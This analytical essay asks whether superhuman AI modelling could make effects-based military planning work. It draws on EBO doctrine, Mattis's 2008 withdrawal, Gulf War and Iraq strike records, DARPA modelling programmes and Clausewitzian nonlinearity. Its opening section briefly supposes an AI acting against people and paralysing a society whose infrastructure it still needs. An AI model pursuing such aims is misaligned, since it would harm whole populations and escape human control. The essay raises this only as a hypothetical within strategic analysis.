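# Could superhuman modelling overcome the unpredictability that defeated effects-based planning?

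## Effects-based planning and the predictions it needed

Effects-based planning is a way of planning a military campaign backwards from the change the attacker wants in an enemy's condition or behaviour. The planner works out which actions would bring that change about, then picks forces and targets. Military texts mostly call it effects-based operations, or EBO. American air planners gave it its modern form in the Gulf War of 1991. In the early 2000s the US military developed it into a formal procedure, with dedicated staffs and databases, for working out how a whole country would respond to pressure. The US command that had promoted the procedure dropped it in 2008, partly because it had come to think the method assumed a level of predictability nobody could achieve.

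It is unclear how far that reason extends. The staffs who tried the method were human and limited to the data and computers of their day. An AI with more data, computing power and skill than any human staff might predict people and institutions far better. But such superhuman modelling might run into much the same trouble, because societies adapt to predictions as well as to bombing.

A government with a superhuman model of a rival society might hope to defeat it by switching off selected parts of it, quickly and with few deaths. A government that believed this possible would probably go to war more readily. An AI acting against people might also want to paralyse a society without destroying it, for instance if it still depended on that society's power stations and factories. How dangerous either would be depends a good deal on whether anyone can foresee what people do under attack. If nobody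 can, a confident attacker is still dangerous, because the plan will go wrong in ways the attacker has not prepared for.

### The enemy as a system

Effects-based planning treats the enemy as a system, a set of connected parts that works only while the connections hold. In *Chaos versus Predictability*, a critique in the Australian Army Journal, Kelly and Kilcullen (2004) trace this idea to Soviet theorists of the 1920s and 1930s, who hoped to make an army collapse by knocking out the nodes that carried its orders and reports. John Warden, a US Air Force colonel, applied the idea to the whole state.

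Warden (2011), in *Strategy and Airpower*, draws the state as five concentric rings. From the centre outwards, they are: leaders; the processes that keep the state alive, such as communications, finance, manufacturing and food distribution; infrastructure; the population; and the fielded forces, meaning the army the state sends to fight. Warden wants planners to work from the centre outwards because armies are replaceable. Britain lost an army at Yorktown in 1781 and recovered quickly. Japan still had large forces fighting well when it surrendered in 1945. A state that has lost its leaders, communications and food supply cannot carry on as before, however many soldiers it has left.

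The result is usually called strategic paralysis, described in War on the Rocks, a defence website, as a condition in which the enemy physically cannot oppose the attacker. To cause it, air planners wanted to strike all the major targets at roughly the same time. *Firing for Effects*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, compares this to bulbs wired in parallel, which all light when the switch closes. Earlier air campaigns had attacked their targets in sequence, starting with the air defences.

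Paralysis was supposed to stop short of destruction. In 1991, on Warden's account, the United States wanted an Iraq too weak to threaten its neighbours but still able to function and defend itself. This is hard to achieve by bombing, because the planner has to know roughly how much damage is enough and how much is too much.

Paralysis appeals partly because it seems to need less foresight than ordinary coercion. A government that loses soldiers may send more, play for time or accept terms, and Warden concedes that its choice is unpredictable. An enemy that cannot act has no such choice. But attacking the centre ring, the leadership, still requires prediction. Warden writes that removing a strong leader will normally reverse the leader's course or slow it considerably. Whether it does depends on who the successors are, what they want, and whether the attack has left them free to give way.

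### Mapping an opponent

Planners can use the rings to decide where to look first, but working out what would follow from a particular strike took a much more elaborate procedure. US Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that developed new concepts for all the American services together, designed one. The fullest official account of its two parts is the command's *Doctrinal Implications of Operational Net Assessment (ONA)* (2004).

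System-of-systems analysis (SoSA) came first. Analysts divided the opponent into six systems (political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information). They charted the nodes in each, which could be people, places or physical things, and then the links within and between the systems. They were looking for points where pressure on one system would affect the others.

Operational net assessment (ONA) turned this map into a set of options. For each effect a commander might want, analysts listed the nodes relevant to it, the possible actions against each node, and the resources each action would take. They also listed the secondary and unintended effects they expected. They put all of this in a database before any crisis began, so that planners could assemble a course of action from links already analysed. Building a database like this could take up to a year.

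The command illustrated the procedure with an imaginary strait. An ordinary plan would aim to keep the Straits of Hondo open to shipping. Under the new procedure, the planner rewrote this objective as a statement about the enemy, "Red", who "does not prevent shipping and friendly access". The planner then broke the statement into parts, which were that Red does not attack ships from the air, attack them by sea or mine the straits. For the mining, the nodes included the airfields and ports from which Red could lay mines. They also included Red's leader and the leaders of neutral countries whose trade would suffer, and the actions against these nodes were diplomatic and economic. The command asked how a commander would know that Red had decided against laying mines, but did not settle the question.

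The designers took into account that an enemy reacts. They described the adversary as a complex adaptive system, had analysts look at the United States from the adversary's point of view, and expected staffs to update the database as a crisis approached. But a stored link between an action and an effect is useful only if it holds when somebody relies on it, which is a strong assumption for links that depend on a leader's thinking.

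Expectations of effects-based planning varied. In a staff college thesis, *Effects-Based Operations*, Major Kevin Admiral of the US Army wrote that earlier commanders had always thought about physical effects but had lacked the tools to examine an adversary's behaviour and work out how to control it (Admiral, 2005). Admiral thought the new method could provide those tools. Davis (2001), in *Effects-Based Operations*, a study for the research institute RAND, was more guarded and included uncertainty in the definition, under which the planner considers direct, indirect and cascading effects that actions may achieve "with different degrees of probability".

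### Three kinds of prediction

The online *Joint Forces Command Glossary* defined an effect as the physical, functional or psychological outcome of an action. These outcomes require quite different predictions. Planners have to predict what an attack will damage (the physical effect), what will then stop working (the functional effect), and what people will do in response (the behavioural effect, a wider term than the glossary's "psychological").

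Suppose an air force bombs a bridge to stop an enemy column. Engineers can predict fairly well whether the bridge will fall from its structure, the weapon and the aim, and a photograph will show within hours whether they were right. Whether the column stops depends on fords, ferries, other crossings and the speed of the repair crews. This is harder to predict, but it is still a traffic problem, and the attacker can check the result by watching the road.

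The planner must also predict how people will react. The enemy commander may retreat, dig in or attack sooner than planned. The government may seek peace terms, or it may show the wreckage on television and call up more men. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which uses the same example, points out that the bombing could enrage local citizens, with unpredictable consequences. A planner who gets the first two predictions right can still lose the campaign by getting the third wrong.

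Effects-based planning relied most on that third prediction, since the command framed its effects as things the adversary does or refrains from doing. Planners also learn least from this kind of prediction. By the command's own description, indirect effects tend to arrive late and are hard to recognise, so a staff may never find out which of its assumptions about people failed. The 2003 invasion of Iraq brought the intended change of regime, but Admiral, an advocate of the method, lists the insurgency and widespread anti-Americanism among the unwanted effects.

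### The arithmetic of a chain

Most plans of this kind need several effects in a row, and the odds fall quickly as the row gets longer. Kelly and Kilcullen offer an example from well before the method had a name. In 1915 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, hoped to break the deadlock in France by knocking Turkey out of the First World War. On their account the plan needed six things to go right in turn:

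1. The fleet silences the Turkish forts at the Dardanelles.
2. The battleships get through the straits.
3. They bombard Constantinople successfully.
4. Turkish resolve collapses.
5. The Balkan states change their allegiances.
6. Austria-Hungary turns back to its old role in the Balkans, leaving Germany isolated.

The first three are military tasks, while the last three require governments to respond to a stimulus as the planner intends.

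If the links are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, a chain of *n* links succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Nobody measured the odds in 1915, so the figures here are only illustrative. At 80% per link, six links give 0.8⁶, or about a 26% chance of success. At 95% per link, they give about 74%. To have a 90% chance overall, the planner needs better than 98% on every link. Even if the three military tasks were certain to succeed, the plan would have only a 51% chance of success with the three political reactions at 80% each.

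Attacking in parallel helps with some of this. Two independent ways of closing a road, each with an 80% chance of success, give a 96% chance that at least one works. A link that depends on one cabinet's decision is harder to duplicate, because the same people weigh every form of pressure and, if they are stubborn, may resist them all.

Assuming that the links are independent can make the estimate of a plan's chances too low or too high. Links often share a cause, which raises the chance that they all succeed. News of a British fleet off Constantinople might have shaken the Turkish cabinet and also persuaded the Balkan states that Germany was losing, in which case the political links would have tended to succeed or fail together. But links can also work against each other, when the means of achieving one make the next less likely. Six links of 80% can therefore give an overall chance anywhere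 from 0%, if they never all hold at once, to 80%, if they always succeed or fail together. At 95% per link, the range narrows to between 70% and 95%.

The planner needs the chance that each link will hold, given that the earlier ones have held and how that was achieved. Kelly and Kilcullen report that when Allied troops landed on Turkish soil, the Turks became firmer allies of Germany. The attempt to complete the first part of the chain had therefore damaged the fourth link.

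However, the Dardanelles should not count as a clear failure of political prediction. Kelly and Kilcullen themselves attribute the defeat to tactical and operational problems that had little to do with the theory behind the plan. The fleet never got through to bombard Constantinople, so the last two links were never tested, and nobody learned whether the Turkish cabinet would have given way.

With a more accurate forecast, the planner would know earlier whether the Balkan states will change sides, though the forecast would not make them more likely to. The planner could then look for a different chain of effects or decide not to act. For a plan with a 26% chance of success, much of the value of superhuman modelling might come from helping the planner decide to call it off.

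### The withdrawal of 2008

General James Mattis of the US Marine Corps made the decision as head of Joint Forces Command. In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* (2008), he announced that the command would immediately stop using, sponsoring or exporting the terms and concepts of effects-based operations, operational net assessment and system-of-systems analysis in its training, doctrine work and support for officers' education.

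The order was narrower than its reputation suggests. It did not apply to NATO's version of the approach, which Mattis thought differed from the American one. It also left in force the existing joint manuals, which used "effects" to mean desired outcomes and, in Mattis's view, contained very little of the original deterministic concept. The US Army had already decided in 2007 that EBO had no place in its doctrine. Michael Adams, writing in *War Room*, the online journal of the Army War College, notes that American planners still use effects to connect tasks with objectives. Adams thinks the mistake was to suggest that enough knowledge would let a planner determine and control a precise combination of effects.

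Mattis listed nine charges against EBO and credited them to the Army, the Marine Corps and other observers. Four are about prediction:

- It assumes a level of predictability that nobody can achieve.
- It cannot correctly anticipate how complex systems such as leaderships, societies and political systems will react.
- It calls for more knowledge of the enemy than anyone can obtain.
- It discounts the human side of war, including passion, imagination and willpower.

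The other five are about organisation:

- It is too prescriptive and overengineered.
- It promotes centralisation and leads to micromanagement from headquarters.
- Staffs lead it, when commanders should.
- It fails to give subordinates clear and timely direction.
- Its terminology is confusing and hard to understand.

The two groups overlap, since an overengineered plan is partly a plan with too many predictions in it. But the distinction matters, because an AI that forecast Red's decisions flawlessly could still serve a headquarters that micromanaged its units and wrote orders nobody could follow. Mattis took the second group seriously. The first piece of evidence in the guidance is a finding that thousands of Israeli officers in the 2006 war against Hezbollah could not understand the terminology of the orders they had to carry out.

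The list is limited as evidence. Mattis's sources for it are an Army doctrine bulletin and slides from a Marine Corps conference, and it reflects the judgement of experienced officers more than test results. The command's earlier verdict was not much better supported. In 2004 it reported that ONA had shown "very strong potential" in a large 2002 exercise, but the command had designed that exercise itself and based its verdict partly on a survey of participants. Neither document gives the number of predictions made and the number that came true, which would be the most useful figures to have.

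Mattis also made an exception in his guidance, accepting that effects-based thinking works against closed systems, meaning well-defined ones such as power grids, road networks and railways, where an attacker can measure the results. In the bridge example, he would therefore accept most of the physical and functional predictions and dispute the behavioural one. The airmen's claims were in some respects no bolder, since the Air Force itself warned that planners could not easily anticipate or quantify effects. But Mattis thought that no amount of technology would ever make the reactions of complex systems predictable, and that even the term "effects-based" implied too much.

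### Three explanations

The criticisms about prediction combine two problems that can occur separately. Planners may know too little about the enemy's current state, and they may be unable to predict what it will do next. Even a modeller who knew almost everything on the first day could still have the second problem.

That could happen in three main ways. Chaos, in the technical sense, is the growth of tiny differences in starting conditions until they dominate the outcome of a system that follows fixed rules. Military writers, including Mattis, Kelly and Kilcullen, often use the word more loosely to mean disorder. Reflexivity is the dependence of a social outcome on what people believe or are told about it, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads depositors to empty it. Counter-adaptation is any change an opponent makes to defeat the attacker's model or plan.

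All three may contribute to irreducible uncertainty, the uncertainty that would remain with the best possible model and all obtainable data. The first two views below differ mainly on how much of it there is in war, and over what span of time.

The knowledge view is that effects-based planning failed because its planners lacked data, models and computing power, so superhuman modelling might make it work. The in-principle view is that nobody can predict war and societies well enough for such plans, so a far more capable modeller would fail too. The other-obstacle view is that something other than a lack of prediction decided the outcome, so even a perfect forecast might have changed little.

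## The view that planners lacked knowledge and computing power

The view that planners lacked knowledge and computing power appeals mostly to people who liked the idea behind effects-based planning but not how Joint Forces Command applied it. Many were airmen, and they began their defence by distinguishing the idea from the command's databases.

### The airmen's reply

David Deptula, the main planner of the air attacks on Iraq in 1991, included a column headed "effects" in the initial attack plan. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* (2013), Deptula complains that the command turned a way of thinking into a checklist of dozens of steps, which made it "too prescriptive and over-engineered". Mattis had used almost the same words. According to the article, operational net assessment and system-of-systems analysis were never part of the airmen's concept, and the command added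 them over the Air Force's objections.

Carpenter and Andrews, both Air Force colonels, had already made this case in *Effects-based Operations: Combat Proven* (Joint Force Quarterly, 2009). They called the command's version an unworkable engineering approach to war and admitted that its promise of certainty had been a fatal flaw. They wanted to keep the idea, drop the promise and let the two procedures succeed or fail separately. Even Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general and fierce critic of the method, conceded in the same issue that Deptula and Warden had been right to plan attacks on systems instead of single targets.

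Jeffrey Hukill, a retired Air Force officer, went further in Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009), arguing that the original concept never claimed complete knowledge of the enemy or complete predictability. As evidence he quoted military manuals, including an Air Force manual's statement that foreseeing outcomes "can never be a perfect science". But those manuals date from 2006 or later, and airmen had been promoting the idea since the early 1990s. Hukill admitted that for most of that time its advocates each used their own definitions. The manuals are therefore weak evidence of what airmen believed in 1991, and the people who wrote them may have become more modest after Iraq went badly.

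If the original idea never depended on accurate forecasts, better forecasts would not fix it. The view that planners lacked knowledge and computing power therefore also requires that forecasts mattered and that the models were not good enough. Ryan Dick, a US Navy officer at the Naval War College, comes close to making this case in *Effects-Based Operations: Useful or Useless* (2010). He blamed the method's decline partly on programmers' continued failure to produce accurate prediction models, and expected better models to show the method's worth.

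Dick's example is the American invasion of Panama in 1989. Dick argues that planners who understood the country's political history would have seen that immediately removing its ruler, Manuel Noriega, would leave a power vacuum and lawlessness. Although this is easier to say twenty years later, it is a fair example of a behavioural effect that ordinary knowledge of a country might have predicted. But even Dick wanted to rename the method "consequence identification", so that staffs would list the plausible consequences of an action, good and bad, without having to predict which would happen.

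### The 1991 scorecard

Davis's 2001 RAND study is the fullest early analysis of what military models left out. Davis found that standard models covered forces and some infrastructure but did very little with decisions and behaviour. He called closing this gap a "grand challenge" that would take years.

Davis also asked how well planners had done in practice, using the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a large study of the 1991 campaign. The comparison looks like this:

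| Target | Planned effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air defences and airfields | Early control of the air; contain or destroy the Iraqi air force | Defence network fell apart, but low-altitude guns and missiles remained; the air force did not engage and later fled to Iran |
| Navy | Control of the sea | All Iraqi combat vessels out of action; Silkworm anti-ship missiles still active |
| Leadership and communications | Disrupt the government; isolate Saddam Hussein from people and troops | Disruption unknown; no leader killed; telecommunications much reduced but not cut |
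| Electricity and oil | Shut down the grid with little lasting damage; cut the flow of fuel to the forces | Grid down quickly, with some unintended damage; refining down 94%; 20% of fuels and lubricants lost |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; Scud missiles | Destroy weapons and production; end the nuclear programme for the long term; prevent use | Only some chemical weapons lost; nuclear programme merely "inconvenienced"; missile launches somewhat reduced |
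| Railways and bridges | Cut supply lines to the front | All bridges down, but the Iraqis found ways round; short-term effects |
| Republican Guard and other ground forces | Destroy the Guard; halve the forces' effectiveness before the ground offensive | Much less effect on the Guard than intended; front-line units at half strength or with very low morale |

Planners came closest to their aims against the navy and the electricity grid. The nuclear programme is the best evidence that they lacked knowledge. The United States did not detect the extent of Iraq's weapons programmes until after the war, which Davis lists among the great intelligence failures. The bridges are poor evidence for this view, because the attackers knew where the bridges were and destroyed them, but the Iraqis then moved supplies by other means.

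Nobody could score the leadership row properly because the disruption is "unknown". But Air & Space Forces Magazine says that Iraq's command and control network no longer existed by the first morning. Airmen who believed that would have misjudged how well their method predicts.

The scorecard is an imperfect test of forecasting because planned effects are aims rather than predictions. A planner may aim to destroy the Republican Guard but privately expect to halve it, so the survey can show that the campaign fell short without showing that anyone made a bad forecast. For actual forecasts, Davis turns to politics, where the record is worse. The United States ended the 1991 war expecting Iraqis to topple Saddam, who stayed in power for another twelve years. In 1999, nearly all of NATO's leaders expected Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, to give in as soon as they bombed, but he held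 out for more than two months.

### A range in place of a forecast

Davis traces such surprises to the nature of complex adaptive systems, whose many parts keep adjusting to each other. The people in a war constantly reassess it, and outsiders see the changes late and indirectly, if at all. Small accidents of timing can matter a great deal, as when an airborne unit reaches a bridge five minutes late because the wind rose early. The same person may also act differently in what look like the same circumstances. Better data would remove some of this uncertainty (a good weather forecast would help the airborne unit), but Davis considers much of it inherent.

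Davis therefore only partly supports the knowledge view, recommending better models but also warning that a single best estimate can be dangerous. Davis proposes exploratory analysis, in which analysts run a simple model many times across the range of plausible assumptions to find out where a plan works and where it fails. Detailed simulations, human war games and history then supply what the simple model leaves out. Davis wanted the models to include morale, cohesion and the reasoning of commanders, even where analysts could give them only rough values, because leaving out a factor amounts to assuming that it has no effect.

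One of Davis's examples shows how this changes a decision. A defender uses long-range weapons to try to stop an invading army. How far the invaders get depends partly on their break point, the level of losses at which they stop fighting, and nobody knows it in advance. The defender's staff estimates that they will most likely halt after 90 km. They might halt after 50 km if things go well, or after 120 km in a bad case, which has roughly a 10% chance. The commander must decide whether to put ground troops in their path. Troops 100 km from the border would be safe on the best estimate, but the invaders would reach them in the bad case. At 150 km, the troops would almost certainly be safe. The commander accepts the nearer line only if having troops there is extremely valuable, and even then under protest.

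Davis wanted simple models for exploratory analysis because detailed ones have too many variables to explore systematically, and thought more computing power alone would not solve this problem. Suppose each uncertain factor can take three values. Ten factors then give about 59,000 combinations, which a laptop can handle. Fifty give more than 10²³, and no plausible computer could run a detailed simulation of each. A superhuman modeller would still need knowledge of the enemy to identify the few factors that matter.

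### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

The clearest case of missing knowledge comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War*, a chapter of the report *Off Target*, counts fifty American air strikes aimed at Iraqi leaders, none of which killed its intended target. The four strikes that its researchers studied closely killed 42 civilians.

The bombs hit precisely where the Americans aimed them, as Slate put it, but the target locations were unreliable. Some came from satellite phones whose manufacturer claimed accuracy only to within 100 metres, which leaves an area of 31,400 square metres, enough for dozens of houses in a crowded district. Someone other than the targeted leader might also have had the phone. Informants were supposed to confirm that the leader was there, but Human Rights Watch found that they were wrong too.

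If the strikes were independent and each had a 10% chance of success, the probability of fifty failures in a row would have been about 0.5%, so the true chance of success was probably below 10%. The probability of thirty failures in a row would have been about 4%, so a staff that kept count would have had good reason to doubt the method by then. But an official at US Central Command, which ran the war, told the researchers that the process for assessing damage was "broken" and could not keep up with the fighting. Even a simple system for recording results might have stopped the later strikes.

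One of the report's authors told RFE/RL (2003) that the military should get better intelligence for such strikes or not conduct them at all. This applies the knowledge view to one kind of attack, and it seems right. Better intelligence can make such strikes succeed, since some strikes on leaders in the 2026 war on Iran did kill their targets. But more of the same data might not have been enough in 2003. Iraqi leaders probably assumed that the Americans were tracking their phones, and Human Rights Watch thinks they may have used the phones to mislead the Americans.

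In these cases, planners didn't know where a particular person was on a particular night. Predicting someone's location is physical prediction, the easiest of the three kinds. The misses don't show whether Iraq would have stopped fighting if one of the bombs had killed Saddam.

### Building the missing models

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to supply models of the harder, behavioural kind. It chose the defence company BAE Systems for the first phase of its Integrated Battle Command programme, according to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Wants a REAL War Sim*. The software was meant to help commanders understand effects in the six categories that system-of-systems analysis used. DARPA later renamed the programme COMPOEX, short for Conflict Modeling, Planning and Outcome Experimentation. *National Security Project*, by the contractor NSI, describes work on simulating how groups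 of leaders make decisions under social influence and outside intervention.

Joint Forces Command was doing something similar in Urban Resolve, a series of computerised experiments that included a simulated Baghdad. Nextgov's *Baghdad reduced to bytes* (2006) called the modelling of political, economic and social factors the most ambitious and controversial part of the experiments. There was demand for such models. While American troops were fighting insurgents, a report by the US National Academies argued that the military needed to understand how its actions would change civilians' attitudes.

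By 2009 COMPOEX had few users. Hansberger (2009) asked officials and contractors who still used it, in an email exchange titled *COMPOEX*. Pacific Command had stopped using it, and Joint Forces Command had it "on the shelf". Pentagon analysts were using it to develop a plan for an African country whose name was secret, and BAE contractors operated it for them. The Army also had a testbed for other social models that was built around COMPOEX. An officer at Joint Forces Command warned that funding might become a problem.

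None of the replies mentions whether a COMPOEX forecast had come true. Joint Forces Command shelved the software within about nine months of Mattis's order, so the order may have mattered more than the software's results. Since nobody had shown that the models failed, COMPOEX's decline neither refutes nor supports the view that planners lacked knowledge and computing power.

A later DARPA programme offers a more practical explanation for the fate of such tools. DARPA's *Causal Exploration* says that existing models need expert modellers to set up, run and interpret them, and rely on databases that are not updated automatically. An AI that read a country's newspapers every night and updated the model would largely remove both obstacles, but the model could still be wrong about the country.

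DARPA has also tried to make up for the shortage of evidence by provoking responses from an enemy. Its COMPASS programme, which DARPA (2018) announced as a way to clarify an enemy's intentions, uses AI and game theory to choose the stimuli that will draw the most revealing responses. DARPA (2020) says military users had an early version to evaluate within a year of the programme's start. Probing has an advantage over passive observation because the planner knows what caused the response. But a government that ignores a small provocation may react quite differently to an attack on its capital.

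### The argument that AI changes the odds

Liikola and Blomvall (2025), both officers, make the current military case for AI in *Beyond Linear Planning*. They argue that planning fails because staffs have more information than human minds can process in the time available, so they simplify the enemy until the plan is manageable. They propose using multi-agent systems, groups of AI programs that divide a problem among themselves and pool the results. These could read intelligence around the clock, compare thousands of courses of action and learn from the enemy's previous actions.

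They expect this to make prediction more accurate and to let AI track an enemy's "centre of gravity", the thing its strength most depends on, as it shifts during a war. Older planners mostly picked one in advance and aimed at it.

Their claims are more careful than those made for the old databases. They treat uncertainty as a premise of planning, and warn that an AI used mainly to condense data could bring back the mechanical planning they want to leave behind. They say that AI-assisted planning might not have prevented Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, carried out by soldiers without insignia, but could have helped officials recognise it sooner. Recognising an attack already under way is much easier than predicting how a society will respond to one.

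Liikola and Blomvall cite an experiment in which teams that included an AI did better than all-human teams in emergency-response scenarios, with better shared awareness and more efficient work. This is useful evidence about staff work, but weaker evidence about predicting an enemy, who, unlike an emergency, is trying to mislead the staff.

*Modern Solution, Ancient Problem* (DeWees, 2018) is more specific about what a machine might measure. DeWees, a US Air Force officer who studied decision-making at Harvard, starts with the ways people misjudge the effect of an attack. They confuse what happened with what they wanted to happen, put a stereotype in place of the real enemy, and look only at the immediate surroundings. They also overestimate how frightened an enemy will be and underestimate how angry, although fear tends to make people stop fighting while anger makes them seek retribution.

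DeWees argues that software can already estimate emotions from voices, faces and text. With records of past reactions, it could learn to predict which attacks frighten people and which enrage them, and could track their reactions for weeks over a wide area. Such measurements would have been far better than anything available in 1991. They would still not be enough to predict policy, since a government may not care that its people are frightened.

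DeWees was more cautious in a later War on the Rocks article, *Measuring War*. AI cannot observe whether an action has made an enemy's leaders less willing to rely on force, so people have to estimate this for each action and enter their estimates in a database, which nobody had built. The officers entering the estimates would be tempted to report success, and an AI trained on their reports would reproduce their optimism. DeWees suggests that the assessors should answer to different bosses from the people who carry out the attacks, and that the military should average several independent judgements. These remedies are sensible, and most would have helped human planners too.

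### Few wars to learn from

DeWees argues for better data by analogy with baseball, where a team with little money succeeded by finding out which statistics mattered most for winning games. Baseball suits this kind of analysis because each major-league team plays 162 games a season under the same rules, and every game contains dozens of nearly identical contests between a pitcher and a batter. Air campaigns against whole countries are rare, and each involves different weapons, allies, grievances and leaders.

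Suppose that governments gave way in five out of ten comparable campaigns. The true rate could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. If they gave way in 500 out of 1,000, it would be between roughly 47% and 53%. A dependable six-link plan requires each link to hold 98% of the time. To show that from the record alone, a planner would want to see about 150 similar attempts without a failure. No such record exists for governments under bombardment.

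Modelling more variables does not help with this, and may make it worse. When a model has more variables than there are past cases, many different versions of it can fit those cases perfectly but give different predictions for the next war. Simulating more wars does not show which version is right. If the model is built on the false assumption that bombing makes a cabinet more willing to negotiate, every run will repeat the mistake. Davis's method at least varies the assumption, which shows the planner how much the results depend on it.

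Supporters of the knowledge view can reasonably reply that a modeller can learn about war from more than whole wars. A campaign contains many smaller events that do repeat, such as repairs to a bridge, the movements of a convoy or the surrender of a company. Fifty strikes on leaders were enough to judge a method of finding them. Davis wanted analysts to collect this kind of evidence from history, exercises and field tests, and AI could gather far more of it. People also apply knowledge from one setting to another. Dick's well-read planner could worry about a power vacuum in Panama without evidence from earlier invasions there. An AI that had read everything available about a country might do the same, and forecasting tests can give some idea of how well.

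This reply is strongest for the physical and functional links in a plan, where events are frequent and the results can be checked. It is much weaker for the enemy's decision to give in, which happens perhaps once in a war and often for reasons that stay hidden. Davis doubted that anyone would ever know precisely why Milosevic capitulated. The bombing was becoming more effective, NATO was visibly preparing a ground invasion, domestic politics had become worrying, and Milosevic may also have been exhausted. Anyone training a model on that war must decide how much credit to give each factor, and an air force will probably favour the bombing.

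## The view that war cannot be predicted in principle

Supporters of the knowledge view think better evidence could partly make up for the shortage of past wars. Mattis and several other critics think no amount of evidence would be enough, because war itself is unpredictable for any modeller.

### Mattis's argument

Mattis argued in the 2008 guidance that military operations involve an "infinite number of variables", so accurately predicting an action's results is scientifically impossible. The enemy is also smart, adapts and, above all, has free will. People under attack show courage, imagination and resolve, and Mattis thought this "denies predictability in most aspects of war". On this view, new technology would not help, because the difficulty lies in the enemy and not in the planner's tools.

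Mattis also warned against assuming that what works in one theatre of war will work in another, which makes it even harder to learn from a small number of past wars.

Mattis thought the search for certainty was itself harmful because it gave American headquarters a "counterproductive information appetite". A staff that expects more data to settle a question will tend to wait for it while the enemy moves. He preferred commanders who state their intent clearly, let subordinates act on it and correct course as reports come in. But an AI that could read every report within seconds would greatly shorten the wait, so this objection is weaker against superhuman modelling than against the staffs of 2008.

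In support, Mattis quoted Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, as saying that a "trinity" of chance, uncertainty and friction makes even the immediate consequences of military action highly conjectural. The sentence is actually Kelly and Kilcullen's, and Clausewitz's own trinity was passion, chance and rational policy. The error matters a little because a forecaster can study policy, meaning what a government wants from the war.

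### Effects of effects

In *Chaos versus Predictability*, Kelly and Kilcullen explain where the forecasts would fail. One example is a guerrilla hiding in a cave, who is also somebody's husband, brother or cousin. To foresee the results of killing the guerrilla, a planner has to know who else is in the cave, who is related to them, and what each relative might do. The relatives' reactions provoke further reactions, the "effects of effects".

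The possibilities multiply quickly, much as the uncertain factors did in Davis's simulations. If an attack has four audiences (the enemy government, its public, a neighbouring state and the voters at home) and each can react in three ways, three successive attacks have more than half a million possible combinations of reactions. A computer can easily list these, but judging which are likely is harder. A planner could still do that if most of the probability fell on a few combinations.

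Kelly and Kilcullen doubt that planners can narrow things down like this, because an attack is also a message, which different audiences read differently. American forces in Somalia in 1993 began with a show of restraint. The clan led by Mohammed Farah Aideed took this as a sign that American generals were reluctant to risk their soldiers' lives in a city, and Aideed later used the streets of Mogadishu to defy them. In an Iraqi city in revolt, some people may see a response as weak while others see it as heavy-handed. The planner then has to work out which group will matter most tomorrow. Kelly and Kilcullen consider cultural knowledge very valuable, but say that even with thorough knowledge, planners cannot be sure how the key people will react under attack.

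Kelly and Kilcullen's most elaborate example is Vietnam. Between 1965 and 1968 the office of Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, used a computer model and many measurements to track whether the United States was winning. It then chose military actions partly for the messages they would send to North Vietnam. The modelling was the most sophisticated of its day. They say it failed mainly because North Vietnam wanted total victory, while the United States was applying force in gradual steps and expected North Vietnam to weigh losses the way the United States did.

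These cases show that planners misread people, but they are weaker evidence that nobody could have read them correctly. An analyst with good sources in Hanoi might have learned that its leaders would settle for nothing less than victory. Aideed's reasoning is easy to follow in hindsight, which suggests that a well-informed outsider might have guessed it. Supporting the in-principle view would require cases in which a planner who knew everything relevant still went wrong, and these are hard to find in history because no planner has ever known that much.

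### Interaction, friction and chance

Alan Beyerchen, a historian at Ohio State University, gave the critics' appeal to Clausewitz a scientific basis in a 1992 paper. The paper is reprinted in *Coping with the Bounds* (1998), a book from CCRP, a Pentagon research programme on command. Beyerchen reads *On War* as the description of a nonlinear system. In a linear system, output is proportional to input and the whole is the sum of its parts, so a planner can break a problem into pieces, solve each one and add up the answers. This method can give badly wrong results in a nonlinear system.

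Beyerchen finds three sources of unpredictability in Clausewitz, one of which is interaction. Clausewitz compared war to a wrestling match. Wrestlers get into positions that neither could hold without the other's weight, so studying one wrestler alone will not reveal those positions. The two sides' moves also feed back on each other. A beaten army loses morale, abandons weapons as it retreats and loses more morale as a result, so a slightly larger defeat can have a much larger effect.

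Friction adds uncertainty about the planner's own side. Beyerchen distinguishes two meanings of the word. The first is the energy armies lose to countless small mishaps, any of which may start with the least important soldier. The second is the garbling of orders and reports as they pass through the ranks. Planners who could read the enemy's mind would still not know exactly when their own attack would start or what the reports on it would leave out. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, argues that new sensors, networks and computers appear to reduce some kinds of friction but amplify others, and may introduce new ones.

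Beyerchen draws on the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who described three forms of chance. In the first, many small causes average out, and statistics can handle the result. In the second, a cause too small to notice grows into a large effect, which is chaos in the technical sense. In the third, people divide the world into parts for convenience and are surprised when the parts affect each other, as when a military staff leaves the enemy's domestic politics to another department. A superhuman modeller could do a lot to reduce the third form by studying the parts together. Only the second looks like a source of irreducible uncertainty.

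Beyerchen's best-known illustration is Clausewitz's image of a theory of war suspended among passion, chance and policy like an object among three magnets. A real pendulum released above three magnets follows a long, intricate path that nobody can reproduce, even though it obeys Newton's laws. Beyerchen claims only that Clausewitz recognised this mixture of order and unpredictability in war, not that he anticipated chaos theory.

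But a reading of Clausewitz cannot establish how strongly real wars amplify small differences. The pendulum is also more predictable than it looks. Friction brings it to rest, normally near one of the three magnets, so anyone who had released it a thousand times could estimate the odds of each fairly well. A planner who only wants to know whether a government will give in may not need to predict the events that lead it to do so.

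Beyerchen also notes that Clausewitz allowed for linear cases, though as exceptions that depend on the political setting. For example, an attacker who demands less can usually expect less resistance. Thomas Czerwinski, the book's author, adds that overwhelming force can make a conflict more nearly linear. If so, a planner with a good model might identify the wars, and the stages of a war, in which forecasts are most reliable.

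### Israel's war in Lebanon

Critics of effects-based planning most often cite Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah, the armed Lebanese movement. The war began on 12 July, when Hezbollah fighters attacked two Israeli army vehicles near the border and, according to RAND, killed three soldiers and captured two. The fighting lasted until 14 August.

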